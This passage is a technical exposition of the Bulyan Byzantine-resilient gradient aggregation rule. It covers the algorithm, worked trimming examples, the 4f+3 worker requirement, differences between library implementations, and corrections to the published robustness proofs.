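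The 2018 settings were far more demanding. For 39 workers and f = 18, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires σ to stay below 0.85% of the gradient's length, and for 57 workers and f = 27 the limit is 0.48%. The first limit is about a tenth of the 0.08 limit that the 2019 measurements exceeded, and meeting it would take roughly 100 times as much data per worker. The two papers used different training set-ups, but Krum very probably had no valid guarantee in either of the 2018 experiments. If so, the experiments don't show the danger that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe, in which an attacker steers a rule to a bad model even though its convergence guarantee holds.

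A rule that misses the noise condition can still withstand an attack. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that researchers use it because they have no other theoretical test. For example, Brute missed its own condition with f = 5 in the 2019 measurements, even at the largest batch size, but withstood the attack in the 2018 experiment with five Byzantine workers out of only 11. Still, in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), Bulyan's inventors, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, considered the need for such low noise the main known weakness of existing defences.

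The worker numbers also favoured the attacker. Both 57 workers with f = 27 and 39 with f = 18 satisfy n = 2f+3, where identical vectors help the attacker most. With 9 Byzantine workers out of 39, the estimated push on CIFAR-10 would be about two-thirds smaller, and the experiments do not show whether Krum would have withstood it.

Both networks were also small, and the results do not carry over simply to larger ones. The push grows with √d when measured in standard deviations of one coordinate, but its absolute size depends on the total noise σ, so it grows with the model only if σ does.

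## Bulyan step by step

Krum accepts whole vectors, so Bulyan uses it only to choose a shortlist. Bulyan then computes each coordinate of the update separately from the shortlisted vectors, so a vector can be on the list without its worst entry reaching the model. El Mhamdi and colleagues named the rule after Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general in north Africa who betrayed the empire.

### The algorithm

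Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f+3 workers and a base rule A, such as Krum. It starts with all n vectors in a received set and an empty selection set, and repeats three steps:

1. Apply A to the vectors in the received set.
2. Find the vector in the received set that is closest to A's output.
3. Move that vector to the selection set.

The selection stage ends when the selection set holds θ = n−2f vectors. Bulyan discards the other 2f vectors, even if all of them are honest. Some later versions stop at n−2f−2 so that Krum always has enough vectors to compare.

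The trimming stage then computes each coordinate of the update G separately. It takes the median of the θ selected values on that coordinate and averages the β = θ−2f values closest to it:

$$G[i] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{X\in M[i]} X[i], \qquad M[i] = \underset{T\subset S,\ |T|=\beta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{X\in T}\big|X[i]-\mathrm{median}[i]\big| .$$

Here S is the selection set, and M[i] is the group of β selected vectors whose i-th entries have the smallest total distance from the median. To find M[i], the server only has to sort the selected vectors by how far their i-th entries are from the median and keep the first β.

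In pseudocode:

```
Bulyan(A, f, V_1 ... V_n):
    R = {V_1, ..., V_n}                  # received set
    S = {}                               # selection set
    repeat n - 2f times:
        U = A(R)
        V = the vector in R closest to U
        move V from R to S
    for each coordinate i = 1 ... d:
        m = median of X[i] over all X in S
        G[i] = mean of the n - 4f values X[i] closest to m
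    return G
```

With 7 workers and f = 1, Bulyan selects five vectors and averages three values on each coordinate. With 39 workers and f = 9, it selects 21 vectors and again averages three values. The number of values averaged, β, is always 3 when n = 4f+3, the smallest number of workers allowed.

If Krum is the base rule, its scores change from call to call. In the pseudocode that El-Mhamdi and colleagues published for a later version, Krum adds up the distances from each vector to its k−f−2 nearest neighbours, where k is the number of vectors left in the received set. Since f stays the same, each call uses one neighbour fewer than the last.

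The median is ambiguous when θ is even, which happens whenever n is even. El Mhamdi and colleagues define it as the selected value with the smallest total distance to all the others. For an odd number of values this is the ordinary median, but for an even number the two middle values tie. Software often uses the midpoint between them instead. The choice usually makes little difference, but it can matter when there is a large gap between the two middle values. Suppose the six selected values are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5.2, and the server averages the four closest to the median. The result is 1.75 if the median is 2, about 3.9 if it is 4, and about 2.9 if it is the midpoint, 3.

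### Which rules Bulyan can wrap

Bulyan wraps another aggregation rule, A, and El Mhamdi and colleagues write the combination as Bulyan(A). Bareilles and colleagues class it as a "meta-aggregation rule", together with bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. Those two methods average groups of vectors before applying a base rule, whereas Bulyan applies the base rule first and averages afterwards.

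The 2018 paper lists Krum, the medoid, the geometric median and Brute as possible base rules. Krum and the medoid output one of the vectors they receive, so Bulyan moves that vector into the selection set. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors, and it rarely coincides with any of them. Brute outputs an average of several vectors. With these two rules, Bulyan moves the received vector nearest to the output into the selection set instead of the output itself. *FedGraM* (2025) still describes the selection stage this way.

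Choosing the vector nearest to the base rule's output gives attackers back some of the leeway that a good base rule removes. Honest gradients all lie about s√d from their common centre. If the geometric median lands close to that centre, a false vector with one huge entry can be nearer to the median than any honest vector, as long as its total deviation from the centre is below roughly s√d. A more accurate base rule therefore does not keep such vectors out of the selection set, and the trimming stage has to deal with them.

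Formally, A must be (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if Bulyan is to inherit that property. The medoid is a doubtful case. El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that nobody knew an angle α for the geometric median. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, from the same year, proved one, under the condition that

$$\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\,\sqrt{n-f}\;\sigma < \|g\| .$$

For 39 workers and f = 9, the factor in front of σ is about 15.6, compared with 18.3 for Krum, so the condition is slightly less strict. But the same paper describes the medoid as not Byzantine resilient. A server can still run Bulyan with the medoid, although Bulyan then has no established guarantee to inherit.

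Brute is too slow for this role because, with 39 workers and f = 9, the first of the 21 calls would have to examine about 212 million groups. El Mhamdi and colleagues used Krum in their Bulyan experiments, and *A Little Is Enough* did the same.

### Trimming by hand

In an example with n = 7 and f = 1, the selection stage has picked four honest vectors and the Byzantine one. On one coordinate, the honest vectors have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the Byzantine vector has 50.

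The median of the five values is 1.1. Their distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 48.9, so the three closest are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their average, 1.0, goes into the update. A plain mean of the five values would have been 10.88.

If the attacker sends 1.25 instead of 50, the median is still 1.1, but the false value is only 0.15 away from it, closer than the honest values 0.9 and 1.4. The server therefore averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25 and gets about 1.12.

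The false value has become part of the update because trimming removes only extreme values, and this one was plausible. The harm in this example is slight, since the four honest values average 1.1. An attacker can do more damage by sending plausible false values on a great many coordinates, always in a harmful direction.

Sending a larger number does not always help the attacker. As the false value rises from 1.1 towards 1.3, the output rises to about 1.13. Beyond 1.3, the honest value 0.9 is closer to the median than the false value is, so the server drops the false value and the output falls back to 1.0. To raise the output as far as possible, an attacker needs a fairly good idea of where the honest values lie.

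### Other ways to trim

*A Little Is Enough* lists Bulyan's trimming beside two other variants. The trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues drops equal numbers of values from both ends, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses it. "Mean around median", from *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, keeps the values closest to the median, as Bulyan's trimming does, but drops only f values, while Bulyan drops 2f.

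Applied to the five values of the example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | False value 50 | False value 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.88 | 1.13 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Drop the largest and the smallest | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Mean around median (keep 4) | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Bulyan's trimming (keep 3) | 1.00 | 1.12 |

With the false value at 50, dropping one value from each end removes 50 and the honest 0.9. The honest 1.4 stays, so the output is above the honest mean. Bulyan's trimming removes 50 and 1.4, so its output is below the honest mean. One example isn't enough to tell which method is more accurate, but the two respond differently to an attacker who exaggerates. When the server drops the same number of values from each end, the output never falls as the false value grows. It levels off at 1.17 once the false value passes 1.4, so the attacker can get the largest possible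 shift by sending any huge number.

In another respect, dropping from both ends is safer. With at most f false values, any false value that survives must lie between two honest ones. If a surviving value were above every honest value, the f values removed from the top would also be false, making f+1 false values in total. Bulyan's trimming doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the honest values are 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.1 and the attacker sends 1.5. The median is 1.0, and the three closest values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. Their average is 1.2, which is higher than every honest value in the selection set. Dropping the largest and smallest values would have given an average of about 0.77.

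Bulyan's trimming guarantees that any false value it keeps is at least as close to the median as f+1 of the honest values in the selection set. The server drops the 2f values farthest from the median. If a false value survives, at most f−1 of the dropped values are false, so at least f+1 are honest. The same reasoning guarantees only one such honest value for mean around median. With f = 9, a false value has to be at least as close to the median as ten honest values to survive Bulyan, but only one to survive mean around median. However, mean around median uses more of the honest data. When the false values are extreme, as with 50 in the table, it drops exactly those and returns the honest mean.

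### Why the output is no worker's vector

The server chooses the β values afresh on every coordinate, so they usually come from different workers. Here are the five selected vectors of the example with a second coordinate added:

| Sender | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Worker 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Worker 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Worker 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Byzantine worker | 50 | 2.1 |
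| Bulyan's output | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The output's first coordinate is the average of the values from workers 1, 2 and 3. Its second coordinate is the average of the values from workers 3 and 4 and the Byzantine worker, whose value there is not extreme. The resulting vector, (1.0, 2.0), is one that no worker sent. The example also shows that trimming does not identify Byzantine workers, so a worker that sends an extreme value on one coordinate can still affect the output on the others.

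*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves that a rule which always outputs one of its inputs has a weakness that a coordinate-wise rule can avoid. The paper considers an attacker who can falsify up to f values on each coordinate, choosing different workers on different coordinates. With 39 workers and f = 9, the attacker needs only five coordinates to put a false entry into every vector, so any vector Krum outputs has at least one false entry. Trimming can withstand this attacker because at most 9 of the 21 selected values on any coordinate are false. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan for a weaker attacker, who controls the same f workers on every coordinate.

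### What each stage contributes

El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted Bulyan to keep the base rule's proven convergence, and they argue that it does because the base rule chose every vector in the selection set. They also wanted a majority of the selected vectors to agree on each coordinate, which the trimming stage is meant to ensure. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) give a similar explanation in *FAT*, in which Krum removes updates that are far away as whole vectors, and trimming removes the large errors on a few coordinates that Krum misses.

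We follow the single-coordinate attack through both stages for a model with a million parameters, 39 workers and f = 9. Each of the nine Byzantine workers sends the honest mean with just under 1,000 × s added to one entry, so its vector is just under s√d from that mean.

In the first call, Krum counts 28 neighbours for each vector. A Byzantine copy scores just under 40ds² and an honest vector about 56ds², so Krum moves a copy to the selection set. Each remaining copy now has one fewer identical neighbour, but Krum also counts only 27 neighbours, so the copies' scores do not change. The honest scores fall by about 2ds² per call and are still about 40ds² in the ninth. By this estimate, Krum selects all nine Byzantine vectors before any honest one, and the other 12 places go to honest vectors.

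The selection stage has therefore not stopped the attack. On the attacked coordinate, the trimming stage receives 12 honest values and nine false ones far above them. The median of the 21 is the second-highest honest value, and the three values closest to it are all honest. For normally distributed noise, their average is typically about s above the true value. Krum alone would have produced an error of nearly 1,000 times s.

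On the other 999,999 coordinates, the nine copies all hold the honest mean, so they form a block of equal values in the middle. The median falls inside this block on about 99% of these coordinates, and there the server averages three of the equal values and gets the honest mean. The attackers thus supply nearly all of the update, and on those coordinates it is more accurate than any single honest gradient.

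Calling Krum repeatedly makes the selection stage somewhat stricter than ranking the vectors once, because each copy that Krum selects leaves the others with one fewer twin. With repeated calls, all nine copies are selected only if the deviation is below about s√d. If the server scores the 39 vectors once and keeps the best 21, all nine are selected with a deviation of up to 1.34s√d. Flower Labs' *Code source de flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025), the implementation of Bulyan in the Flower training framework, uses a single ranking by default, selecting all θ vectors with one call to a Multi-Krum function that users can replace. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a third procedure, in which each call discards the vector with the highest score. This also keeps the twins together, and the limit is again 1.34s√d. These differences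 hardly matter against the single-coordinate attack, because trimming removes the one large entry in any case.

It is less clear whether Bulyan needs its selection stage. If the stage is there to provide a convergence proof, some coordinate-wise filters already have their own. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves that the coordinate-wise median is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient as long as √(n−f)·σ is less than the length of the true gradient. With 39 workers and f = 9, the factor multiplying σ is about 5.5 for the median and 17.3 for mean around median. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same factor as Krum, 18.3, so by this test the median alone tolerates more than three times as much noise. Both coordinate-wise rules also work whenever honest workers form a majority.

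El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against their own attack with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers. On MNIST with an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and GeoMed again produced ineffective models, even though only about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. Bulyan reached the same accuracy as an average of the honest gradients alone. At a learning rate of 0.2, Krum and GeoMed withstood the attack, but training was needlessly slow. On CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.25, the attack affected Krum and GeoMed but not Bulyan. Adding the trimming stage to Krum therefore defeated the single-coordinate attack in these runs. The comparison did not include trimming without Krum, so we cannot tell from it whether the selection stage helped.

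## Why Bulyan needs 4f+3 workers

Krum needs 2f+3 workers, and a coordinate-wise median needs 2f+1. Bulyan needs 4f+3, about twice as many as either, because each vector Krum selects leaves one fewer to compare in the next call.

### Deriving the requirement

Let θ be the number of vectors in the selection set. It has an upper and a lower limit:

1. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f+3 vectors in every call. The first call has n vectors and each later call has one fewer, so the last has n−θ+1. This gives n−θ+1 ≥ 2f+3, or θ ≤ n−2f−2.
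2. The median must lie between honest values even if all f Byzantine vectors are in the selection set. This requires θ ≥ 2f+1.
3. A suitable θ exists only if the upper limit is at least as large as the lower one:

$$n-2f-2 \;\ge\; 2f+1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; 4f+3 .$$

The median needs only 2f+1 vectors because f values then lie on each side of it. If the median is itself a false value, at most f−1 other false values remain, too few to fill either side, so each side contains an honest value. With only 2f vectors, this fails. For example, if f = 1 and the two selected values are 1.0 and 50, either could be false, and the midpoint is 25.5.

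Bulyan must select at least 2f+1 vectors and leave at least 2f+2 unselected, so it needs at least 4f+3 workers. The first limit comes from the median and matters most when Krum has selected all f Byzantine vectors, while the second comes from Krum and matters most when all f are still unselected at its last call. The attackers decide which of these happens, so the server has to satisfy both limits.

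The derivation shows that 4f+3 workers are enough for this combination of rules, but other two-stage rules can need fewer. The Krum variant with one more neighbour works whenever fewer than half the vectors are Byzantine, so its last call needs only 2f+1 vectors. The same steps then give n ≥ 4f+1, which is two fewer workers.

### How many Byzantine workers this allows

The largest permitted f is (n−3)/2 for Krum and (n−3)/4 for Bulyan, rounded down.

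| Workers (n) | Largest f for Krum | Largest f for Bulyan | Byzantine share under Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 39 | 18 | 9 | 23.1% |
| 51 | 24 | 12 | 23.5% |
| 103 | 50 | 25 | 24.3% |

Bulyan tolerates a Byzantine share of at most 1/4 − 3/(4n), which approaches but never reaches one quarter as n grows. Tolerating one more Byzantine worker requires four more workers in total, compared with two for Krum.

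The requirement is hardest to meet when there are few workers. With six workers, Krum can tolerate one Byzantine worker, but Bulyan can tolerate none. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only model updates to the server.

### Two versions of the selection stage

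The 2018 version of Bulyan sets θ above its upper limit. El Mhamdi and colleagues state that every call to Krum has the 2f+3 vectors it needs, although one of their proofs gives the number as 2f+2. Their algorithm selects n−2f vectors, so the last call has only 2f+1. Adding workers does not help, because the number of selected vectors grows with n.

With seven workers and f = 1, the five calls to Krum receive 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 vectors. When k vectors remain, Krum scores each one by its k−f−2 nearest neighbours, so it uses 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 neighbours. In the last call all three vectors score zero, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

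For larger f, the last call is worse than a tie. With 39 workers and f = 9, it has 19 vectors, and Krum counts eight neighbours for each. If nine identical Byzantine vectors remain, each is at distance zero from the other eight, so its score is zero. Every honest score is positive, so Krum selects a Byzantine vector, even if all its entries are a billion.

This vector does little damage because trimming discards 18 of the 21 selected values on each coordinate. But it weakens the argument that Bulyan inherits Krum's guarantee by using Krum to choose every vector in the selection set, because that guarantee does not hold in the last two calls.

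In 2019 El-Mhamdi and colleagues published multi-Bulyan, a version that also averages several of Krum's lowest-scoring vectors in each call. Its pseudocode sets θ = n−2f−2, so the last call receives exactly 2f+3 vectors, but a proof in the same paper still refers to n−2f calls.

The smaller selection set leaves fewer values to average, since β = θ−2f becomes n−4f−2. With n = 4f+3, β is 1, so if Bulyan otherwise stays the same, each coordinate of the update is the median of the selected values. (Multi-Bulyan uses whichever of its averages is closest to the median.) Against the single-coordinate attack with 39 workers and f = 9, the median of the 19 selected values is the highest of the ten honest ones, typically about 1.5s above the true value, compared with an error of about s in the 2018 version. Adding two workers brings β back to 3.

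El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured multi-Bulyan's running time with odd numbers of workers from 7 to 39, using the largest permitted f each time. By their formula, β alternates between 1 and 3 in those tests.

### What other papers and public code do

Most later descriptions, including that of Tripathi and colleagues, keep the 2018 number of n−2f picks. *A Little Is Enough* also keeps it, and justifies the limit of (n−3)/4 by saying that each Krum call then has more than 2f vectors. That is true, but Krum's proof requires 2f+3. If 2f+1 were enough, Bulyan would need only 4f+1 workers.

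The Flower framework also selects n−2f vectors, but it ranks them all once instead of choosing them one at a time from a shrinking set. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), every score therefore uses n−f−2 neighbours. That is at least 3f+1 when n ≥ 4f+3, as Bulyan requires, so f identical vectors cannot have a score of zero.

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum is resilient when it averages up to n−f−2 of the lowest-scoring vectors. Flower selects n−2f vectors, which is within that limit for f ≥ 2 but exceeds it by one when f = 1. Because Flower ranks the vectors only once, the steps above would again give a minimum of 4f+1, but Flower Labs keep the published requirement of 4f+3.

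In FedSecurity, a library of defences for federated learning, *bulyan_defense.py* calls Krum repeatedly to make n−2f picks. It scores each vector by adding up the k−f smallest distances, unsquared, instead of k−f−2 squared ones. In the last call each score contains f+1 distances, so the score of a Byzantine vector with f−1 identical copies also includes its distances to two honest vectors. Krum can therefore no longer pick a vector that is extremely far away. The code averages n−4f−1 values on each coordinate, one fewer than the 2018 paper, so it averages only two at the minimum number of workers.

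These differences matter when comparing experiments. With 39 workers and f = 9, the server averages three values per coordinate in the 2018 version and in Flower, two in FedSecurity, and one if the server stops after 19 picks.

### Selection can raise the Byzantine share

Bulyan discards 2f vectors during selection, or 2f+2 in the later version, and they may all be honest. With 39 workers and f = 9, the attackers submit 23% of the vectors. If Krum selects all nine of theirs, Bulyan discards 18 of the 30 honest vectors, and the attackers' share rises to 9 of 21, or 43%, before trimming. In the later version, it discards 20 honest vectors, and the attackers' share rises to 9 of 19, or 47%.

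Honest vectors still form a majority of the selection set, as the derivation requires, but at the minimum number of workers they outnumber corrupted vectors by only three, or by one in the later version. *A Little Is Enough* notes that corrupted workers can make up as much as half of the selection set, which gives small shifts more influence on the median. Extra workers reduce the effect. With 78 workers and f still at 9, the attackers' share rises only from 11.5% of all workers to 15% of the selection set.

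Repeated calls to Krum also make it easier for distant copies to enter the selection set. Krum counts fewer neighbours as the received set shrinks, but the attackers' copies remain until Krum selects them. In the first call, a Byzantine vector has 28 neighbours, and eight of them are copies of it. When 21 vectors are left, it has only ten neighbours, and eight of them are still copies.

If k vectors remain and none of the f identical Byzantine vectors has been selected, the earlier score comparison shows that Krum picks one of them as long as its deviation from the honest mean satisfies

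$$\|\Delta\| \le s\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{k-3}{k-2f-1}} .$$

For f = 9, this limit is 1.34s√d with all 39 vectors present, 3s√d with 21 left, and 4.12s√d with 20 left. With 19 left, the denominator is zero, so there is no limit.

Once Krum has selected a copy, the others have one fewer twin, so they do not all follow automatically. Repeating the score comparison for every call gives these totals:

| Deviation of the nine copies | Selected in 19 picks | Selected in 21 picks |
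|---|---|---|
| Just below s√d | 9 | 9 |
| Just below 1.34s√d | 6 | 6 |
| Just below 2s√d | 3 | 4 |
| Just below 3s√d | 1 | 2 |
| Above 4.12s√d | 0 | 1 |

Attackers therefore have to choose between placing their vectors far from the honest mean and getting many of them selected. At a distance of 3s√d, only one or two are selected, too few to move the median much. These totals again assume independent noise and many parameters, so real gradients could change individual selections where the scores are close.

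### If f is too low

These calculations assume that f is at least the true number of Byzantine workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat the choice of f as a separate problem and mention a data centre where about 1% of machines fail each day. At that rate, if failures are independent, ten faults among 39 machines on the same day would be extremely unlikely. An operator worried about deliberate attacks has no such failure rate on which to base f.

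Setting f too low does not always cause immediate failure. Suppose nine of 39 workers carry out the single-coordinate attack on a model with a million parameters, but the operator set f = 5. Bulyan selects 29 vectors, possibly including all nine false ones, then discards the ten values farthest from the median on each coordinate. Those ten include any huge values the attackers sent, so the attack fails.

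With f = 4, Bulyan selects 31 vectors and discards only eight values per coordinate. One of the nine huge values stays among the 23 that the server averages, so a false entry of nearly 1,000s causes an error of about 43s on that parameter. Trimming can remove up to 2f extreme values as long as the median is honest, but this is a side effect of the design that Bulyan's guarantee does not cover.

In Flower, f, the number of malicious nodes, defaults to zero. With f = 0, Bulyan selects every vector, keeps every value on each coordinate and returns the plain mean, which a single Byzantine worker can control. The operator therefore has to set f explicitly to get any protection.

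Setting f as high as possible is safer but discards more honest data. With 39 workers, the 2018 version averages 35 values per coordinate at f = 1 and 3 at f = 9.

### If the server samples clients

In federated learning, the server often contacts only a random sample of clients in each round. The limit on f then applies to each sample, so some rounds will exceed it even if the average share of Byzantine clients is acceptable.

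Suppose the server draws 39 clients per round from a very large pool and sets f = 9. The number of Byzantine clients in the sample then follows a binomial distribution:

| Byzantine share of the pool | Rounds with 10 or more | Rounds with 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 24% | 14% |

All three shares are below the 23% that Bulyan permits for 39 workers. In a round with 10 Byzantine clients, the guarantee no longer applies, but if Bulyan selects 21 vectors, at least 11 of them are still honest. With 11 Byzantine clients, the attackers can hold a majority of the selected vectors, so the median on the attacked coordinate can be false and the full error of nearly 1,000s can enter the update. At a 15% share, this could happen in about 25 of 1,000 rounds. If Bulyan selects 19 vectors instead, 10 Byzantine clients are enough for a majority.

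Attackers who can communicate can send honest gradients while they are too few and attack only when the sample contains enough of them. An operator who samples clients therefore has to choose f large enough for rounds with unusually many attackers, which requires either a larger sample or a smaller share of Byzantine clients in the pool.

Bulyan can end up with too few vectors when clients don't reply. Flower Labs have the server count the valid replies and skip aggregation if there are fewer than 4f+3. If it contacts exactly 4f+3 clients, one silent client can block that round's model update. To continue despite f silent clients, the server has to contact at least 5f+3, or 48 for f = 9. FedSecurity checks the requirement only against the configured number of clients per round, so missing replies can leave Bulyan with fewer vectors than it needs without triggering the check.

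## What Bulyan's proofs establish

El Mhamdi and colleagues claim two guarantees for Bulyan when at most f workers are Byzantine. Proposition 2 limits the error on each coordinate of the update. Corollary 1 states that Bulyan keeps the (α, f)-Byzantine resilience of its base rule, so training still converges. Both published proofs contain invalid steps, but a different argument proves most of what was claimed.

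### The bound on each coordinate

Let G be Bulyan's output and $V_k$ the gradient of any honest worker. Proposition 2 states that, on every coordinate i,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|G[i]-V_k[i]\big| = O\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\right) .$$

O(·) means "at most a constant times", where the constant does not depend on d. If all coordinates are equally noisy, σ/√d equals s, so Bulyan's output should stay within a few standard deviations of every honest value. A distance test alone lets an attacker move one coordinate by s√d. For a million parameters and s = 0.01, that is an error of 10, compared with a few hundredths for Bulyan.

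Bulyan reduces the leeway by a factor of √d, from s√d to s, where s is the noise on one coordinate. In terms of the noise of the whole vector, σ = s√d, the same reduction is from σ to σ/√d. The abstract by El Mhamdi and colleagues mixes the two units. It describes a reduction from at least order √d, in units of s, to order 1/√d, in units of σ, which makes the improvement look like a factor of d. The leeway shrinks as models grow only if σ stays fixed. If every new parameter brings its own noise s, the leeway stays at about s.

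### Where the published proof fails

The proof of Proposition 2 has four steps:

1. Take any value b that the server keeps on coordinate i. The server drops 2f values, and all of them are at least as far from the median as b.
2. At least f of the dropped values lie on each side of the median, so there is an honest value at or below b and another at or above it.
3. The gap between b and any honest value is then at most the gap between some two honest values.
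4. Two honest gradients are O(σ) apart as whole vectors, so they are O(σ/√d) apart on one coordinate.

The argument first goes wrong in claiming that f dropped values lie on each side. Trimming drops the values farthest from the median, whichever side they are on, and the attackers can put all of their values on the same side.

The earlier trimming example, with honest values 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.1 and a false value of 1.5, is a counterexample. The server drops 0 and 0.2, which are both below the median, and keeps 1.5 even though no honest value in the selection set is higher.

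The proof also has a gap in how it takes averages. It treats the honest values on either side of b as independent draws, like the gradients of two workers chosen in advance. But the proof picks these values by their position, and the attackers influence which ones it picks. For example, the largest of 30 honest values is typically much farther from the rest than a random one is.

### A bound that holds

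We can repair the argument by comparing b with the median instead of looking for honest values on both sides of b. At least f of the 2f dropped values are honest, and each is at least as far from the median as b is. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest honest values on this coordinate. The median lies between those two values because honest vectors form a majority of the selection set. A dropped honest value is therefore at most R from the median, and so is b.

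Since every kept value is within R of the median, so is their average G[i]. Any honest value is also within R of the median, which gives

$$\big|G[i]-V_k[i]\big| \le 2R .$$

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* uses nearly the same method for mean around median. It shows that the rule's output is no farther from the median than the farthest honest value is.

For normally distributed noise, the range of 30 honest values averages about 4.1s, so the bound is about 8.2s. For noise of any shape with standard deviation s, the range averages at most s√(2(n−f−1)), or 7.6s for 30 honest workers, so the bound is about 15s. Both bounds are multiples of s that do not depend on d, as Proposition 2 claims. In practice, attackers cause much less error. If all nine enter the selection set and choose the most damaging values they can, the output is typically about 1.3s from the true gradient on that coordinate.

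The constant does depend on n, which the O(·) notation hides. At the minimum of 4f+3 workers, if Krum selects all f Byzantine vectors and their values lie above the honest ones, the median is the second-highest honest value in the selection set. With more workers, that value is more extreme:

| Workers | f | Typical error of the median, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.3s |
| 39 | 9 | 1.1s |
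| 103 | 25 | 1.6s |
| 403 | 100 | 2.2s |

The growth is slow for normal noise. If honest gradients occasionally have very large entries, it can be as fast as √n.

### Uneven noise

The last step of the published proof divides the distance between two honest gradients by √d. This is correct only if the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates. Suppose a model has a million parameters, but only 100 of them are noisy, and the total noise is σ = 10. Each noisy coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, while σ/√d is 0.01. Two honest workers typically differ by about 1 on a noisy coordinate, so even an honest gradient would violate the stated bound.

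The repaired bound avoids this problem because it uses the range of the honest values on the coordinate in question. The error on coordinate i is at most a constant times $s_i$, the standard deviation on that coordinate. The average of $s_i$ over all coordinates is at most σ/√d, so Proposition 2 holds on average over the coordinates but not for every coordinate.

The noise in the 2018 paper's MNIST network was uneven across weights. Some edge pixels are black in every image, and if black is coded as zero, as is usual, the weights attached to those pixels get no gradient from the data. All honest workers send the same value for such a weight, so R is zero and Bulyan returns that value exactly. Under Krum, an attacker can put all of its allowed distance from the honest vectors into one such weight.

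### Does Bulyan inherit convergence?

Corollary 1 states that Bulyan(A) is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if the base rule A is. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that every selected vector comes from a call to A, so it lies within ‖g‖·sin α of the true gradient g. They then treat Bulyan's output as an average of β of these vectors, and such an average cannot be farther from g than the vectors are on average.

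However, Bulyan averages different vectors on different coordinates, and the errors can combine badly. Take n = 7 and f = 1, so that Bulyan selects five vectors and keeps three values per coordinate. Let the true gradient be (4, 4, 4, 4, 4), and suppose the selection set looks like this:

| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
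| Vector 2 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Vector 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Vector 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Vector 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bulyan's output | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each vector is about 8.7 from the true gradient, which has length about 8.9. All five therefore lie in the kind of ball the resilience proofs use, and each has a positive component along the gradient. But on every coordinate, three of the five values are −1, so the server keeps those three and its output points exactly opposite to the true gradient.

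This example refutes a step in the proof but not the corollary itself, which concerns the average output over the honest workers' random mini-batches. The proof has another problem because it needs a limit on how far A's output typically is from g, while resilience limits how far the *average* output is from g. An honest gradient, for example, equals g on average but is typically about σ away from it.

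The proof also describes the successive picks as independent and identically distributed because the workers do not draw new samples between calls. But reusing the same vectors makes the picks dependent. Each call to Krum removes the vector with the lowest score, so the honest vectors that remain are no longer a random sample. Krum's theorem assumes that they are, so it covers only the first call.

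### A convergence proof without the base rule

The coordinate argument can provide the missing guarantee. Let $D_i$ be the largest distance between an honest value on coordinate $i$ and the true value $g[i]$.

1. The median lies between honest values, so it is within $D_i$ of g[i].
2. Every honest value is therefore within $2D_i$ of the median.
3. A kept value is no farther from the median than some honest value, so it is within $2D_i$ of the median and $3D_i$ of g[i]. The same is true of the average G[i].
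4. The average of $D_i^2$ is at most $(n-f)s_i^2$, because the largest of n−f squared deviations is no more than their sum.

Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G-g\|^2 \;\le\; 9\sum_{i=1}^d \mathbb{E}\,D_i^2 \;\le\; 9\,(n-f)\,\sigma^2 .$$

If 3√(n−f)·σ is less than ‖g‖, the average output lies in a ball around g that excludes the origin, and the first condition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience follows with sin α = 3√(n−f)·σ/‖g‖. The same steps with zero in place of g[i] show that no entry of the output is more than three times the largest honest entry on that coordinate, which gives the second condition, on the size of the output. Under its usual assumptions, Blanchard and colleagues' convergence theorem then applies to Bulyan.

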